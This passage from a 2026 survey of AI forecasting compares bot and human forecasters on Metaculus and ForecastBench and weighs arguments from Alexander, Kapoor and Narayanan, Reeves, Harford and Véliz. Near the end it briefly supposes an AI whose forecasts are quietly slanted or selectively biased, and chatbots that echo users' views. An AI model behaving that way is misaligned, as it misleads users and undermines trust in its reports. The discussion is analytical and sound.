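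*AI Forecasting in 2026* puts the rate of improvement at 0.9 points a month, so a six-month lead amounts to 5.4 points per question. If a chatbot gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, a specialised system with that lead would typically have given it about 74%. A hedge fund that trades on hundreds of forecasts might pay well for those four percentage points, but someone deciding whether to delay a product launch may not notice them.

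The startups mostly build on other companies' models, so a better model helps both sides and doesn't necessarily close the gap between them. But it can make the startups' contribution look small. FutureSearch tests its ensemble against single models that run inside its own research agent. In April, on 1,417 past questions, the ensemble had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.130 for the best single model. Over the summer, on a newer set of questions, its lead was only about 0.005. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Opus 5 in the same test improved the score by 0.011, about twice as much as the ensemble added to Opus 5.

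The two sets of questions differ, and Opus 5 had the advantage of more recent training data. Every model also used FutureSearch's agent, so the test doesn't measure what the agent adds to a plain chatbot. It therefore measures the value of combining forecasts better than the whole lead.

Competition among bots is increasing too. MiniBench, Metaculus's recurring two-week contest, grew from 111 entrants in early June to 407 in the round that began on 19 October. FutureSearch won three of the eight rounds that began between 1 June and 7 September, then placed fifth, seventh and seventeenth in the next three. The winner of the round that began on 5 October ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and appears from its name to have been one of Metaculus's own bots. Luck can have a large effect on the results of a two-week contest. Over the whole summer tournament, laertes and FutureSearch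 took the top two places among more than 270 bots, 20 points apart.

Agarwal, an investor in Preseen, expects the company's data and feedback from resolved questions to preserve its lead. FutureSearch similarly adjusts each answer after its agents finish, using what its system has learned from thousands of earlier forecasts. The company reports that this step improved all nine forecasters it tested, four of them significantly.

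These advantages are real but don't look hard to copy. Mantic made 45,000 training questions by having language models read the news, and a large AI company could do the same with far more computing power. xAI and Google DeepMind already had entries that scored close to the superforecasters on ForecastBench in July. Alexander calls the startups' protection from competitors "pretty small" and sees no reason why ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't offer the same service. The startups' best protection may be private data or clients' trust in a long public record, since a company can't get either just by building a better general model.

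### De Neufville's change of mind

In 2025, de Neufville doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting, because they seemed poor at producing new insights near the limits of human knowledge. By August 2026 the models were solving important open problems in mathematics, and de Neufville dropped the objection.

De Neufville also came to think that thorough research matters more than judgment. In de Neufville's view, models still generally have worse judgment than people because they lack the sense of how things usually go that people get from life experience, but agents can do research that people don't have time for.

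An invented example shows how a forecaster with worse judgment can still make better forecasts. Suppose a forecast has two independent sources of error, one in the base rate and one in the adjustment for the case at hand. The typical combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

| Forecaster | Base-rate error | Judgment error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person working from memory | 10 points | 5 points | 11.2 points |
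| AI with good records to search | 3 points | 8 points | 8.5 points |
| AI with no useful records | 10 points | 8 points | 12.8 points |

Despite its worse judgment, the AI beats a human forecaster when good records exist, but it loses when they don't. De Neufville's argument is therefore strongest for elections, economic figures and other events with a long history, and weakest for a new kind of crisis. De Neufville works with Preseen, which would benefit if clients accepted the argument, but de Neufville had earlier been publicly sceptical and listed the agents' faults when reversing that view.

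### What human forecasters say they add

Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has the opposite interest, says its clients mostly ask the kind of question in the table's last row, with few useful records to search. If that is right, good results on Metaculus may be weak evidence of how well AI systems would do the work Good Judgment is paid for. Its claim would be easier to assess if it published a sample of its clients' questions with its own forecasts and those of several AI systems.

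Good Judgment also has a question team that helps clients decide what to ask, according to its *Who are the Superforecasters?* The company warns that without topics from real decision-makers, forecasting risks becoming "a parlor game". Even Alexander's question about colds needed this sort of help, because halving the number of colds isn't the same as halving the number of people who catch one.

FutureSearch's documentation describes a client who asked about raising a price without describing the business. The system assumed a typical company and forecast 660 to 22,000 subscribers if the price stayed the same. When the client added two sentences about current subscribers, cancellations and new customers, the range narrowed to 1,900 to 2,480. The first range was too wide to be useful, though the second isn't necessarily accurate. The client had the missing facts, and web research would not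 have found them.

AI can also ask for those facts, though. Alexander suggests telling a chatbot to rewrite a vague question and check the new wording before it forecasts, and Good Judgment uses AI to generate questions. Deciding which question matters is still harder to hand over, because it depends on what the client wants and what the client could still change.

Good Judgment bases its case for discussion on its randomised trials, in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals. The trials are good evidence for putting people in teams, but they don't show that a human team beats a team of bots. Metaculus's Pros also discussed their questions, and Wilson found them only 0.26 points ahead in the summer.

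The last claimed advantage is restraint. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted sharply to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's forecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no sign that it would stop, and they were right. The company argues that an AI that relies on market prices can't show this restraint, because its forecasts will move whenever the market does.

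The argument is sound for an AI that copies the market, but other systems can be sceptical. FutureSearch found that most of the questions on which Opus 5 had most outperformed other models were correct "no" forecasts about whether something would happen by a deadline. The bank collapse is also a single example, chosen by a company that sells forecasts. A forecaster who always discounts dramatic news will look good whenever the news turns out not to matter, so a fair test would also include cases where it did.

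### Does a human edit improve an AI forecast?

De Neufville now thinks the open question is how much human supervision forecasting agents still need. Good Judgment's answer is "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". It uses AI throughout its work but always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients. Its July post gives no figures for its forecasters' accuracy with and without AI, so clients can't tell from it how much the human review improves a forecast.

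Metaculus's results are only indirect evidence of how much human judgment adds to AI forecasts. Its Pros have some experience with AI tools, so their near-tie with the bots partly compares people using AI with AI alone. If human judgment added a great deal, the Pros should have won more clearly. But the comparison doesn't show what the Pros would have forecast without AI, or how a Pro's edits would have changed a bot's forecast.

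The arithmetic of averaging suggests when a person should help. If an AI's typical error is a, a person's is h and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the typical error of a simple average is

√(a² + h² + 2ρah) / 2

For an AI with a typical error of 10 points, this gives:

| Person's typical error | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) | Mostly shared errors (ρ = 0.9) |
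|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7.1 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| 15 points | 9.0 | 10.9 | 12.2 |
| 20 points | 11.2 | 13.2 | 14.7 |

Averaging the AI's forecast with that of an equally accurate person always improves on the AI's alone, though hardly at all when both make the same mistakes. A less accurate person helps only by making different mistakes. Reviewers therefore have a reason to write down their own forecast before they see the AI's, since someone who starts from the AI's number and reads its reasons will probably share many of its errors. A client who knows that the reviewer is less accurate can also give the reviewer's forecast less weight.

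Reviewers may do more good by looking for blunders than by adjusting every number. One bot maker lost 90 peer points on a question because the bot thought the event had already happened. A reviewer who caught one such mistake in every fifty questions would add an average of 1.8 points per question, more than the Pros' lead over the bot team in the spring. The reviewer would have to leave most other forecasts alone, because needless changes could easily cancel the gain.

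A direct test would score four forecasts for each question: the AI's, the person's, the person's edit of the AI's, and a simple average of the first two. If the edit didn't beat the average, the client could skip the review and combine the forecasts with a formula.

### Political scientists, a crowd and three AI systems

Bright Line Watch's July 2026 comparison of forecasts about American politics includes some parts of such a test, but the political scientists' forecasts covered only six events.

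The dates complicate any scoring:

| Forecaster | Date of forecasts |
|---|---|
| Mantic | 16 June |
| Preseen | 8 July for yes/no questions, 21 July for three-stage ones |
| FutureSearch | 7 to 27 July |
| Political scientists | up to 27 July |
| Metaculus users | as of 11 August |

Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening between 16 June and the end of the year, with the same risk each day. The chance falls to 16% if it hasn't happened by 27 July, and to 15% if it hasn't happened by 11 August. Mantic's 20% forecast and the Metaculus users' 15% forecast would then reflect the same view. Later forecasters may also have seen news that Mantic's system couldn't.

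Bright Line Watch reports both the political scientists' median forecast and a forecast corrected for their pessimism. The AI systems should be compared with both. An AI that beat only the uncorrected median might be less pessimistic than the experts without understanding politics any better, and a simple formula could correct for the pessimism.

On 19 August, Bright Line Watch checked which questions had resolved. It keeps resolved and annulled yes/no questions in the table, so nobody can improve a forecaster's record by removing the questions it got wrong. But six events are too few to rank the experts against the AI systems. If scores varied by 18 points from question to question, as they did between Metaculus's teams in the spring, the average gap over six questions would be uncertain by about 19 points either way, nearly as much as the Pros' biggest lead over the bots in any season.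 All six events also concern the same country in the same year, so one political shock could decide several of them.

Nobody in the comparison edited an AI's forecast, but anyone can still use the table to test whether combining people and AI helps. As questions resolve, they can average the experts' forecasts with an AI system's and see whether the average is more accurate than either alone. The same test with Metaculus users' forecasts could become informative sooner, because those forecasts cover more of the questions.

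## Arguments about whether to rely on AI forecasts

AI now forecasts questions that resolve within a few months about as accurately as skilled people do. Whether it will become more accurate than they are depends on how much of the remaining error anyone could remove. In 2026, writers argued about that and about what people might lose by leaving forecasting to machines, even very accurate ones.

### Have people already reached the limit?

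Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people on geopolitical questions. Their prediction depends on what they call "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, just as nobody can have a better than one in six chance of guessing the roll of a fair die.

The Brier score shows what this means. If an event's true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

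q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Part of a forecaster's average Brier score comes from chance and the rest from the forecaster's error. For events with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and one who is always 10 percentage points off averages 0.22. An AI that removed that error would improve the second forecaster's score by less than 5%.

Nobody can observe an event's true chance. Suppose the best human forecasters give 70% to each of ten events, and seven happen. Each event may have had a 70% chance, or six may have had a 90% chance and four a 40% chance, and the forecasters missed a fact that would have told them which were which. Seven events would happen on average in either case, so the forecasters would look perfectly calibrated. In the second case, someone who found the missing fact would average a Brier score of 0.15 instead of 0.21. People's own record therefore can't show whether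 they have reached the limit of accuracy, and it takes a better forecaster to show that they haven't.

A tie between bots and people therefore fits both views, since bots that were overtaking people would also tie with them for a season or two.

Results over the next year should help show which view is right. If bots keep gaining 0.9 points a month on the Pros, the score of −0.26 that Wilson reported for summer 2026 would rise to about +10.5 by summer 2027, more than three times the standard error of this summer's comparison. At that score, the bots would typically give the actual outcome 78% where the Pros gave it 70%. If people are near the limit, the score should stay within a few points of zero. The change from spring to summer can't show which view is right, because four months of steady improvement would have added only 3.6 points, about the same as the standard error of that change.

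Even a clear lead for the bots might not refute Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. It covers geopolitical events, so a lead built on company earnings wouldn't count against it. They also aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. Metaculus could test whether poor calibration explained the lead by recalibrating the Pros' forecasts with a formula, as some bot makers do with their bots' forecasts.

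The prediction applies particularly to teams of people with "simple automated tools". A language model that reads 200 sources is more than a simple tool, so if bots beat Pros who use such a model, the prediction fails badly. A continued tie would be harder to interpret, because the Pros might be keeping up only by using better AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan's reasoning is weak when applied to forecasting, because a faster forecaster can do more research. They say that people's main disadvantage against machines is speed, which matters little in most areas because few tasks need fast calculations or reactions. De Neufville thinks bots can still improve a lot, partly because some of their faults look easy to fix. If bots can tie with people despite those faults, fixing them should put the bots ahead, unless the faults barely affect their scores.

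### How much better a forecaster could be

In July, Daniel Reeves argued in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that there is a limit to how accurate forecasts can get. Reeves had co-written a 2010 study that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller for American football games and 6% smaller for films' box office takings. If markets full of motivated traders could barely beat a simple formula, there may not be much more that any forecaster could predict.

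Scott Alexander replied in August (*Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Astral Codex Ten) and gave 70–30 odds that AI would forecast far better than the best people. He pointed out that sports leagues use salary caps and drafts to even out the teams and keep games unpredictable. In the sports data, markets beat a constant 50% forecast by 0.04 Brier points. Metaculus's Pros beat it by 0.13, so the limit on forecasting sports can't be the limit on forecasting world events.

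That is a good answer to anyone who would apply the football figure directly, but it doesn't show that the Pros have room to improve. Some questions are easy. About 70% of Metaculus's yes/no questions resolve No, so a forecaster who always said 30% would gain 0.04 without knowing anything about the events. Reeves and colleagues also anticipated the point about evenly matched teams. When they looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, the markets still had only a small advantage over a model based on past results.

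Alexander then estimated how good the best possible AI might be by borrowing the size of earlier advances. One comparison uses Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters. Alexander imagined a prediction market at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, and asked what the AI would forecast on average. The last column converts the answer into points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale:

| If AI's advance over the best people matched... | AI's average forecast | Lead over the market |
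|---|---|---|
| markets' advance over simple models | 54% | 8 points |
| Samotsvety's advance over earlier superforecasters | 56% | 11 points |
| chess programs' advance over people | 62% | 22 points |

Moving from 50% to 54% corresponds to 8 points, which is close to the Pros' lead over the bot team in late 2024. The largest figure is slightly more than the Pros' biggest lead in any season. Even the low estimate would therefore be a meaningful win for AI.

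The estimates are very rough, and Alexander admits that they rest partly on guesses and on calculations by AI. All three also assume that a further advance is possible, which Reeves doubts. The chess comparison is the weakest because chess involves no chance, so it can't show how much of the error in forecasting comes from chance.

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander admitted finding no decisive refutation of Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction. Alexander cares whether it holds for reasons beyond forecasting: if AI levels off at the human limit in forecasting, it may do so in persuasion and research too, and if it doesn't, people should worry more about those skills.

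### Harford on what a number leaves out

Tim Harford's column *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* appeared on his website on 15 October, but the text dates from mid-September. An Arabic translation, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟* (2026), came out on 17 September. Neither version mentions the Metaculus Cup, so the column is a response to AI forecasting in general, and mainly to ForecastBench.

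Harford is impressed that specialised AI has drawn level with superforecasters there, but calls their score of 68.9 "a lot better than guesswork and a lot worse than omniscience". This is a useful warning to anyone who expects certainty from a "superforecaster". But the gap between their score and a perfect 100 doesn't show how much the forecasters got wrong. If every event had a 70% chance of happening, someone who knew those exact chances would score only 54 on the same index. It is more useful for clients to compare the score with that of the forecasts they would otherwise use.

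Harford also argues that people who rely on AI forecasts, however accurate, miss the thinking involved in planning, just as someone who has a language model write an essay misses the thinking that goes into drafting it. A good scenario-planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think about surprises in an organised way, which a probability delivered in five minutes doesn't do.

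This is a strong reason to keep holding such exercises, but a weak reason to ignore the AI's forecast. A group could write down its own forecasts first, then compare them with the AI's and argue about the differences. Most decisions never get a planning exercise, so a $5 forecast usually replaces a guess. The main risk is that an organisation that used to hold the exercise cancels it because the forecast is cheaper. Harford gives no evidence of how often that happens.

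De Neufville also thinks a single probability is of limited use, because decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so, and they need to explore many alternatives. Convening people to do this is often too slow and expensive, and De Neufville expects AI to make it easier. AI would then meet the need for explanations, but a manager who reads a good explanation has still done less thinking than one who had to produce it.

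Harford also cites research by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes, who found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Harford attributes this to good forecasting requiring an open mind, an ability to see the world as others do and a willingness to admit mistakes. People get this benefit by making forecasts themselves, so they wouldn't get it by relying on an AI's forecasts.

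How much society would lose is less clear. Only about fifty people answer most of a typical Cup's questions. A bot's win also doesn't stop anyone from entering, just as chess programs didn't stop people from playing chess. Professional forecasters have more reason to leave if clients stop paying them. The benefit could matter much more if schools or government departments ran tournaments for their own sake, which they could do no matter how good the bots became.

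A week later, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mocked the habit of making up a number when asked whether AI will kill everyone. Tetlock has long argued for using numbers. At a June panel described in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), he said that experts prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, because nobody can then prove them wrong. The two positions are compatible. A number makes a forecaster accountable only if the question resolves and the forecaster answers many like it, and the question of human extinction meets neither condition.

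### Véliz on prediction and control

Harford is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems that make these forecasts, and quotes the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who says the only way to be sure where someone will be tomorrow is to "make them be there". In Next Big Idea Club's *The Future Is Too Important to Leave to the Algorithms*, Véliz gives the extreme case of jailing people, which makes it easy to predict where they will be. Véliz thinks that forecasting people's fates accurately comes close to treating them as things, and that accuracy doesn't justify this.

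Véliz (2026), in *Prophecy*, argues that predictions about people tend to be self-fulfilling and mainly promise power over others. Lending shows how a prediction can fulfil itself. Suppose an applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting at the normal interest rate and a 30% chance at a much higher one. A model forecasts 30%, so the lender charges the higher rate, and 30% of such applicants then default. The model looks perfectly calibrated, although its forecast led to most of the defaults. A scoring rule can't detect this harm, because it only compares the forecast with what happened.

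The argument is much weaker for the Cup's questions. A bot that gives a 3% chance of a coup in Thailand cannot cause or prevent one. Véliz's worry also applies to much older technology. Kapoor and Narayanan listed about 50 kinds of system that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, including whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods. A good forecasting bot could make such predictions cheaper and extend them to more parts of life, so the danger depends mostly on what its owner asks it and what power the owner has over the people concerned.

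Véliz also connects prediction with the decline of democracy, noting that ancient Rome was obsessed with divination when the Republic fell. This is thin evidence, since people may turn to fortune-tellers because their institutions are already failing. *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a review in The Philosopher, questions another of Véliz's claims, that statements about the future aren't factual, on the grounds that two plus two will surely still equal four tomorrow. Forecasters don't need to settle that dispute, because a probability expresses uncertainty about an outcome and they can score it once the outcome is known.

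Véliz advises preparing more and predicting less, which is often sensible. For example, a $1 million flood barrier that would prevent a $50 million loss is worth building whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. A client who already has forecasts of 7% and 9% therefore gains nothing from finding out which is better. Better forecasts help when the decision is close, or when there are too many dangers to prepare for all of them.

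Juliette Kayyem, a former American homeland security official, spoke at the Harvard panel about how to use forecasts in a disaster. She wants them to inform officials up to the point of decision, but wants a person to judge and take responsibility before anyone acts. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually fails, because the person either approves decisions without examining them or loses out to a less careful rival. They prefer audits and monitoring. Kayyem's rule seems workable for an evacuation order, which an official gives rarely and has to defend in public, but it would work less well for an agency that receives hundreds of AI warnings a week.

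### Alexander's proposal for tested opinions

Alexander hopes forecasting will give AI a safe way to have opinions. AI companies mostly try to keep their chatbots neutral, so a chatbot may decline to answer a disputed question or repeat what the user already thinks. Alexander thinks this is a waste, because better thinking could help most on disputed questions. But if companies let AI take sides, it might take the side of its maker, a government or an angry public.

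A forecast falls between a fact and an opinion, and researchers can test the system that makes it. If a user asked Alexander's ideal AI how to vote, it would describe what the country might look like under each candidate and discuss which outcome the user would prefer, without recommending a candidate. If the user asked whether to marry someone, it might read the couple's messages and give an 85% chance of divorce within five years.

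Relying on the AI is attractive because it would have earned some trust on questions with known answers. But its record comes mostly from short-range questions. The voter is asking what each candidate would cause, and AI has done worse on conditional questions. The marriage forecast is also the kind Véliz warns about, because a couple who heard "85%" might give up sooner, and their divorce would then count as a success for the AI.

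An accurate AI could also be biased in which outcomes it forecasts. It might correctly predict unemployment under both candidates but leave out the chance of war. Testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal this bias, because every forecast would be accurate. A voter could avoid this bias by asking about the outcomes they care about, but only if they thought of them.

A slant in the forecasts could be hard to detect. If a company raised its system's forecasts from 70% to 75% on politically sensitive questions, it would take about 320 resolved forecasts to show that those events happen only 70% of the time. Comparing several companies' forecasts, or checking them against a market price, would expose a large slant sooner.

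Alexander doubts that people will listen to AI forecasts, because many already post false claims that they could have caught by asking their own chatbots. In Alexander's more hopeful scenario, AI makes some very good predictions over many years and people gradually learn to trust it.

### The treaty forecast that Alexander rejected

Alexander's own reaction to an unwelcome forecast shows how hard this may be. Alexander asked two systems about the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI, which people in Alexander's movement had put money and energy into getting. The systems gave it only 1% and 2.2%. Alexander had an "uh oh" moment but kept hoping, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved accurate. Alexander admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay predicting that other people would be too stubborn to trust AI forecasters.

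Some evidence supports making an exception. Alexander notes that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did, and Todd found the same for recent progress.

But a treaty depends more on politics than on technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people with a good record of predicting AI earned it on technical questions. Its example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known set of predictions that was mostly right about technology but mostly wrong about politics and culture. On that evidence, AI experts have little reason to trust their own judgment over a forecaster's about what the United States and China will sign.

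Alexander could also have accepted the forecast in part. Suppose someone thinks the treaty has a 10% chance and the AI systems forecast 1.5%. Averaging the two in log-odds gives about 4%, and giving the AI a quarter of the weight gives about 6%. Someone who stays at 10% is treating the AI's forecast as worthless. It would be more honest to decide which kinds of question to trust an AI on before seeing its answers, since it is easy to find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome forecast.

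In November, Alexander cited an Economist article for the Cup result and asked how far that success extends to less ordinary kinds of question. The treaty's supporters need an answer to one of these, which is how much their campaign raises the treaty's chances. They can't decide whether to stop from the 1% forecast alone. If the campaign raises the chance from 0.5% to 1%, it could still be worth a great deal of money. And if donors read the forecast and gave up, the treaty would become even less likely, and its failure would seem to confirm the AI's forecast.
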